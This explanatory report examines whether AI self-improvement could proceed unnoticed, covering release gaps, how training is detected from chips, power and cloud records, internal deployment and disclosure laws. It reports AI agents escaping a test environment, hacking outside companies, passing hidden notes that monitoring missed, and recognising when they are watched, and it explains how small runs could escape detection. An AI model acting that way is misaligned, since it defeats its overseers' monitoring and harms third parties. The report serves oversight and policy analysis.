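John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He said that using AI models to train and improve other models had produced minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's figures, which show AI doing more and more of the research, and argued that research speeds up as AI takes it over because AI works much faster than people.

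Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, interviewed three researchers for Der Spiegel. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, said current systems don't qualify as self-improving because people still decide which part of the code to improve, and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results. Yang considers the second problem more serious, because an AI that can't tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after its first attempt. This fits the weight-editing experiments, in which random edits filtered by a test sometimes did as well as the model's own edits.

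Jeff Clune, of the University of British Columbia, believes that solutions exist for all the obstacles to self-improving AI and only need refining. He gave a 10% chance of achieving it within two years and 50% within five. He also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on the idea for more than three decades, expects the real leap to come when robots can build more robots. Self-improvement that required factories would be slow and hard to hide.

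The people quoted here disagree mostly about a word. None of them denies that AI systems help to build their successors, or claims that AI systems already do it alone. A more useful test is whether an improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one. Wen (2026) applies roughly this test in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, and notes that repeated optimisation isn't enough to pass it. An AI can speed up a piece of code ten times in a row without getting any better at speeding up code. Wen found that some systems have improved how they make later improvements, but only in limited settings, and that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

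### Have new models been coming faster?

If AI research has sped up, one might expect less time between models. The answer depends on which releases one counts:

| Models | Release dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | March 2023, August 2025 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025, by mid-September 2026 | about 13 months |
| Gemini 1 to Gemini 2 | December 2023, December 2024 | 12 months |
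| Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 | December 2024, November 2025 | 11 months |
| Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 | November 2025, October 2026 | 11 months |

The time between numbered generations fell by more than half at OpenAI and hardly changed at Google. Neither trend is strong evidence, because each company decides which models get a new number.

Smaller updates have become somewhat more frequent. Anthropic's main releases were three to four months apart in 2024 and early 2025. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out in November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra by mid-September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

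Google's four Gemini 4 models came out even closer together, but they offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are better understood as versions of one generation than as four rounds of self-improvement. Google released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 13 October and 18 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*), an average of one every twelve days.

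Release dates also depend on decisions that have little to do with the speed of research. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, after its agents compromised its research systems. A company that releases models twice as often, with half the improvement each time, is also not progressing any faster.

Anthropic cites a measure of capability, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete. It has been doubling about every four months, or growing about 8-fold a year. Earlier, it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The three models Anthropic uses as examples don't show this acceleration. Their time horizons rose about 22-fold in the first year, from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half, and 8-fold in the second, to 12 hours.

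The timing also makes it unlikely that AI research agents started the acceleration that Epoch AI found. It began around the time reasoning models arrived in late 2024, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

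## What physical traces does training leave, and who can see them?

However much of the research AI systems take over, they still need chips to train a successor. Somebody has to buy those chips, put them in a building, and supply the building with electricity and cooling. The developer can look up what its chips are doing. Everyone else has to work it out from whatever evidence reaches them:

| Trace | Who sees it | What it reveals |
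|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Chipmakers, distributors, governments that license exports | Who bought how many chips, and when |
| Construction and permits | Local authorities, neighbours, anyone with satellite images | Where a data centre is, how big it will be and roughly when it will open |
| Power and cooling | The site's operator and its utility; the public sees only the equipment outdoors | How much computing the site can do and, for those with a meter, how busy it is |
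| Network traffic | The site's operator; for links between sites, whoever runs the link | Whether large groups of chips are working together |
| Bills and job records | The developer and its cloud provider | Which customer or team used how many chips, and for how long |

A government could demand any of these records, if it had the legal power and knew what to ask for.

### Orders, permits and rooftops

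Chip orders are the earliest trace, and a few companies know about nearly all the large ones. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. The public has to rely mainly on estimates of total sales. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may not appear in the chipmakers' records.

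Outsiders can follow construction much more easily than training runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Even that pace gives observers many months' notice of new capacity. They get no such notice when a developer starts a training run in an existing building.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find these sites and estimate their size. They look in satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They also search local permit databases. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs an air quality permit for them, and the permit lists how many there are and their power.

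The cooling equipment is a good guide to electricity use because nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the fans alone, Epoch AI estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. It can then estimate the number of chips:

chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

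The overhead accounts for other equipment the chips need, such as memory and networking. Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74 for some servers. With that factor, a building that has 100 megawatts for computing and chips that draw 1,000 watts each holds about 57,000 chips.

About 80% of the time, Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a 100-megawatt site could appear to have a capacity of anywhere from 71 to 140 megawatts. Errors can be larger. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

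Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI's database began with 13 of the largest sites in the United States. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could easily be from 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing power. Companies can also buy a satellite-based model of data centres from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

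People who live near the largest sites can see them without satellite images. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes are good evidence that the public notices the buildings, but they don't suggest that anyone outside knows what the chips are computing.

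### A building shows capacity, not use

A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, run experiments or train a new model, and Epoch AI notes that the sites in its database may do all three. Switching between these uses requires no new building, permit or chip order. If a company moved 50,000 chips from serving customers to training a new model, a satellite image taken the next day would look the same.

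Outsiders often don't know which company is using a site. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from larger companies, and Epoch AI says the arrangement at a given site is often secret.

A site's capacity can still rule out some training runs. A site with 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would need almost four years to repeat Grok 4's training. Anyone who knows the site's size can be confident that no such run will finish there in three months. But finding a site with 200,000 chips shows only that a run of that size is possible.

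Construction is the most visible part of training, and the leading developers have already finished much of it, which significantly weakens the argument from retraining.

### Can a power meter tell training from other work?

Training has a recognisable pattern of power use. When a model answers a question, the chips only run the input through the network. In training, they also calculate gradients and update the weights. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second.

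Modern chips already measure some of the physical traces of training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine kinds of reading once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of Nvidia chip.

Their program used these readings to decide whether a chip was training a model, and it was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training jobs and mistook about 3% of the other jobs for training. In a data centre with 100 training jobs and 10,000 others, it would flag about 99 of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 300 of the others. A cloud provider could adjust the program to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training jobs.

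A cloud provider can take these readings from its own machines to check on a customer. It is harder for a regulator to check on the company that owns the machines, because the readings pass through that company's software. In that case, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need chips with built-in protection against tampering.

The regulator could instead take its own measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. From these they could tell training, answering and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because the chip mostly moves data during that step and uses less power. But all the recordings came from one chip, and a regulator would need physical access to every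 chip it wanted to check.

A meter on the main supply would be far more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that uses the once-a-second rhythm in a whole site's power use to detect training. It needs at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill is no use. The method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm in 1% of observations without a run. At 288 observations a day, a site with no large run would set off about three false alarms daily unless the regulator combined the results.

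The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is, since Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. In their model of a busy data centre, the run they were looking for used 90% of the AI computing power, while smaller training jobs counted as normal background. The method is therefore suited to finding a run that dominates a site, and may be little help in finding a small one. In all three studies, deliberate disguise made training harder to detect, though it usually had some drawback for the operator.

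Researchers have suggested more direct measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking whether the weights in a chip's memory keep changing, as they do in training, and estimates that this would take up to three years to develop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside chips that would count the calculations each chip performs, which would be particularly useful for enforcing a limit in FLOP.

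Even a perfect training detector would leave open the most important question, which is whether the training is part of self-improvement. Developers train models all the time, and experiments, routine product updates and self-improvement all involve adjusting weights. Reinforcement learning is also harder to tell apart from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, as it does for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning and longer thinking become more powerful.

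### What the cloud provider knows

If a customer rents 100,000 chips for three months, the cloud provider can see this in its billing records and doesn't need to infer the size of the job from power use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) therefore treats cloud companies as possible intermediaries between developers and regulators. These companies could ignore the vast majority of jobs, because frontier training is much larger than almost anything else their customers do.

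Bills show the amount of computing more reliably than its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether the general data that providers already collect could identify the type of job. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that it often could. But a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report on it.

The US government has now made some customer checks compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes a gap in earlier export controls that had let Chinese companies use restricted chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in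 China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Data centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An H100 counts as 15,840 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining needed.

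A group of 760 chips is far too small to identify from a satellite image, so the rule depends on sales and customer records. It restricts access to the chips whatever the customer does with them, except for commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops, so it mostly avoids having to tell training from other work.

### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed proposal for checking what chips do is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. It sets three limits on training:

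| Training compute | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | A report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | A ban |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, for any training | A ban |

These limits are very low by current standards. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

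Before a monitored run, the developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Countries could also request inspections at short notice, compare the register with chipmakers' sales records, and use their own intelligence services. The draft relies on inspectors because secure monitoring built into the chips would, by its estimate, take another two to five years to develop.

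The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Finding every cluster of that size would be difficult. The draft describes data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It describes the prospects at 1,000 chips as "unclear" and says finding clusters of fewer than 100 would probably be quite difficult.

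The limits also have to tighten as training methods improve. In a 2026 version of the paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To prevent the same capabilities, governments would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

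Scher and colleagues are more worried about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump in fine-tuning, or in the use of finished models, could undermine the treaty with little warning. They think the draft treaty would work if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist and that better methods could weaken the treaty.

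A small training run can already improve a model substantially. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 512 chips and made the model much better at competition maths. If the chips worked at 5–20% of their top speed, the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, the run used roughly 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would have required DeepSeek to get approval for the run but would not have banned it.

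### Training across many sites

Spreading a training run over several sites makes each site smaller without reducing the total number of chips or amount of electricity needed. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each use about as much electricity as one site with 100,000, and the run usually takes longer because links between sites are slower than links within one.

The links also carry a lot of traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each slope takes two bytes, and a site sends out a full set of slopes every ten seconds. The link would then carry 1.6 terabits a second, 64 times the speed at which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster. Whoever runs the link could measure the traffic but couldn't tell its purpose from the volume alone.

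Satellite images are a poor way to add up computing power across sites, since they don't show which buildings are working together. Ownership and rental records are better for this. The US chip rule counts linked data centres as one when it applies its limit, and the MIRI draft counts all chips that work together over a network.

### What 1% of a large cluster can do

A run could also be small compared with everything else at the same site. Take 1% of a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. In 90 days, those 1,000 chips perform:

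1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

What that amounts to depends on the kind of training:

| Training job | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|
| A leading run in late 2026, if the growth trend held | over 300 years |
| Grok 4 | 40 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | 87 days |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | about 4 days |
| Distillation into a model with 32 billion weights | under 1.5 hours |

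These times assume that the work divides cleanly among the chips. Nobody could pretrain a frontier model on 1% of this cluster, so the claim that retraining is visible holds up well for the largest runs. It doesn't hold for post-training, because the same chips could repeat R1-Zero's training about 21 times in 90 days.

People outside the company would almost certainly not notice a run on 1,000 chips. By Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, that many chips draw about 1.3 of the whole cluster's 126 megawatts, which is far less than the error in a satellite estimate of the site's power use. If the chips would otherwise have been doing other work, the site's total power use would hardly change.

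The larger the cluster, the more computation 1% of it can also do. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is about 15 times as powerful, and 1% of it could perform about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. MIRI estimates that only about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

Whether the developer would notice depends mostly on how it records compute use. A thousand chips running for 90 days use 2.16 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3 million to $6.5 million to rent. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, so it would be easy to overlook in the total bill. It would be easier to notice in a list of jobs that gives each one's owner and purpose, because it would be one of the larger entries.

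## What do outsiders learn about models used only inside a company?

A developer's job records show who is training what, but they are private. Most of what a company does with a model before releasing it is also private. "Internal deployment" means using a model for the developer's own work, such as writing training code or running experiments, whether or not the developer ever releases it.

Satellite images and power readings can't show which model a company is using. If a company switches its research agents to a stronger model, the agents still run on the same chips in the same data centre, and customers keep using the old model. Research could speed up this way for months before anyone outside had a reason to ask about it.

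### How far ahead the internal model can be

The public rarely learns when a company first used a model internally. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), and released it seven months later. The lag for GPT-6 Astra is less certain. Axios reported that OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on Astra around the end of July 2026, and the public had it by mid-September. But when the briefings took place, OpenAI was already crediting Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, so its staff must have been using it before then.

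When a company releases its models after a fixed delay, more of its progress is hidden from outsiders as research speeds up. Suppose it releases every model 90 days after its staff start using it. On release day, the internal model is one generation ahead of the public one if each generation takes 90 days, and six generations ahead if each takes 15. With a 20% improvement per generation, the internal model is 1.2 times as good as the public one in the first case and about three times as good in the second.

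Careful testing before release makes the lag longer, and the developer can usually go on using the model in the meantime.

### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, which have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

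OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed the pretraining of one recent model to allow for more security. In these statements, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

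The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" could mean one generation ahead or several, but the companies' announcements support the basic claim. Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that one of its mathematicians had produced with an unreleased Claude research model, and OpenAI used an unreleased model to help prove hundreds of other results. The public heard about these models because the companies wanted to announce the results. A company that used the same model only to improve its training code would have much less reason to announce anything.

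Keeping the strongest models internal might protect the public from misuse, but it would leave outsiders knowing less about them, because many disclosure duties begin only when a company releases a model.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply with the EU rules by following a voluntary code of practice.

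| Law | What the developer reports | To whom | How soon | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How it manages catastrophic risk, including from internal use | The public | Changes within 30 days | The document, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the time of release | The document, with redactions |
| SB 53 | Summary of any risk assessment of internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Nothing |
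| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The same office | 15 days | A yearly anonymised report |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A yearly report from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed 10^25 FLOP or will do so | The European Commission | Two weeks | A list of such models |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing by default |

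If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### California's rules on internal use

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A model that only the company's own staff and agents use is not deployed, so it needs no public report, however capable it is. Even for a released model, the report must give the release date but not the date the company began using the model internally.

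The law does require every large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But the developer sets its own thresholds, and the framework describes procedures, so it need not mention any particular model.

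The three-monthly summaries are the closest a government gets to learning what happens inside a company. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, developers submit them to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The state must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could apparently comply without saying when it began using its strongest model or how much of its research that model does.

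"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A doubling in the pace of AI research would not qualify by itself, although a company might decide that it made one of these outcomes more likely.

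After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his broader earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

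The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general could still embarrass a company, but the fine alone is unlikely to change what a leading developer discloses.

### New York and the European Union

New York's law uses much of the same language as SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An incident report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The department can share these reports with other authorities, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). However, the law exempts them from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes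 the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. New York is preparing to enforce the rest. Large developers can already register, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

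The EU's AI Act is harder to interpret. It applies to companies that place models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. An introductory passage says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence says that models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, should always have to meet the relevant duties. A company could plausibly cite the first sentence to argue that a model kept for research is exempt, and a regulator could cite the second to dispute this if the model is among the most capable.

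The Commission can receive the two-week notice before a model is released, because a developer usually knows in advance how much compute a training run will use. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, but it isn't due until about the time of release.

### What companies and evaluators reveal

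System cards usually contain more technical detail than the law requires. But they describe a model that is about to reach customers, and the company may have used it quite differently internally. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI told reporters that models inside the companies often lack safeguards and "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

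OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said it had not applied the safety monitoring it normally uses for public models during the tests in which Claude broke into three companies. Readers would learn little about either situation from a system card that reports how well a model behaves with its safeguards on.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July 2026, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its models were responsible. Later reports revealed that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to each other for months beforehand, and OpenAI's own account showed that its monitoring had not flagged what they were doing. So outsiders learned about months of hidden activity only after it had harmed another company. When agents stay inside their developer's systems and speed up its research, there is no outside victim to report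 them.

Outside evaluators can see much more than the public, but the developer controls their access and often what they can publish. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment, although METR was free to say that evidence was missing.

Governments also withhold some of what they know about evaluation. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it. Officials may learn a good deal from such tests without the public knowing what they looked for.

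### Staff who speak out

Employees can report things that no law requires their company to disclose. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years argues that models are now so good at recognising when people are watching them that tests are poor evidence of how the models would behave unobserved. If that is right, even the staff may not know how their models would behave when unobserved. Employees can publish this kind of judgement without revealing secrets about a particular model, but sharing specific evidence is riskier.

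On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

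Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. A company has good reason to control who sends sensitive information to outside organisations, even ones it works with. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, staff will probably share less if they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, and the evaluator's report will then be less reliable.

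SB 53 offers limited help in a case like this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an outside evaluator such as METR. It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed it to this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models and notices that AI has taken over most of the research may well not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but speeding up research is not illegal.

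The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluators. METR depends on developers for access, so it has to consider whether they might not invite it back after an unwelcome report.

The remaining channel is a leak to the press, such as the one behind the Axios report. Leaks can alert outsiders that something is happening, but they are unpredictable and usually lack the details needed to judge how serious it is.

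### Reporting internal use before release

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could automate its own research without outsiders noticing. The report warned that this might lead to a loss of control over the systems or give a small group too much power. It recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, restrict what internal systems can access, and share specific information with governments. SB 53 later included parts of the recommendations on safety frameworks and information sharing.

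Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. This would fill the most obvious gap in the existing rules. Suppose a company starts using a new model for research on 1 January, its successor on 1 July, the next on 1 October and another on 16 November, and each model does most of the work of developing the next. The generation times are 181, 92 and 46 days, each about half the one before. If the company released only the first two models, six months apart, customers would not see this acceleration, but a regulator with all four dates would.

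The dates would also help regulators enforce other rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and a regulator could enforce it only if the regulator knew when the model started helping.

Ord acknowledges that some improvement loops have no clear generations, and a company that updates a model's weights every few hours could report almost any generation time. Regulators would need a common rule for what counts as a new model. They would also need to know which model helped build which, since overlapping projects can make the loop look shorter than it is.

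California is considering more direct oversight. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November 2026. These include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, information about automated AI research, and power for the state to limit recursive self-improvement. The proposals would not bind anyone until the state turned them into rules. Testing during training would matter most here, because it would let someone outside the company examine a model before its staff came to depend on it.

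In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi says California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Ziosi describes the law's purpose fairly, but evidence collected mainly at release will arrive late if the important changes happen earlier.

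### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Describing how an internal model speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which is why Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence. Detailing an unreleased model's abilities could also show thieves which weights are worth stealing. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports confidential, saying that information in them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

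These objections are strongest for methods and security arrangements. The date a company began using a model reveals much less, although competitors could still use it to guess release plans. A regulator could receive the dates in confidence and publish only whether generation times were getting shorter.

Several states may soon hold confidential reports, which also have to be protected from theft. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would not have to build its own system, but a single store of reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target for theft.

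Even when the regulator is well informed, secrecy prevents anyone else from checking whether it understood a report or acted on it. California's yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, which begin in January 2027, must be anonymised and leave out trade secrets. So few companies train models of this size that the state may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

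## Do the arguments for catastrophic risk need a sudden, hidden leap?

The argument from retraining ends by assuming that self-improving AI is dangerous because it might leap ahead suddenly and in secret. If that were the whole danger, the need for long training runs in large buildings would remove most of it. In September 2025, critics and defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, argued over much the same point. The book is about superintelligence, or AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds it with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

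Clara Collier (2025) objected in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that this case depends on a sudden leap. Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that it doesn't. Both take the danger of superintelligence seriously, but they disagree about what it depends on.

### Four premises

Most arguments for catastrophe, including the one in the book, have roughly four premises:

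| Premise | Does it need sudden growth? | Does it need hidden growth? |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI far more capable than themselves | No | No |
| Its goals are not the ones they intended | No | No |
| It can gain control | No, though a sudden lead over rivals would help | No, though it may have to hide its plans |
| People can't correct the mistake in time | Only if nothing else prevents correction | Only if nothing else prevents correction |

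The first premise could come true after fifty years of slow, public progress as easily as overnight. Chess programs, for example, improved in public view for decades and kept improving past human level.

The second premise is that developers reward behaviour in training but don't choose the goals that produce it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains this with the book's analogy to evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream and Doritos. A training run could produce the same kind of mismatch even if it were longer and more visible. Kraus also gives a good reason to doubt the analogy. Nobody oversaw evolution, whereas engineers can pause training, run tests and make changes, and slow training gives them more opportunities to do so.

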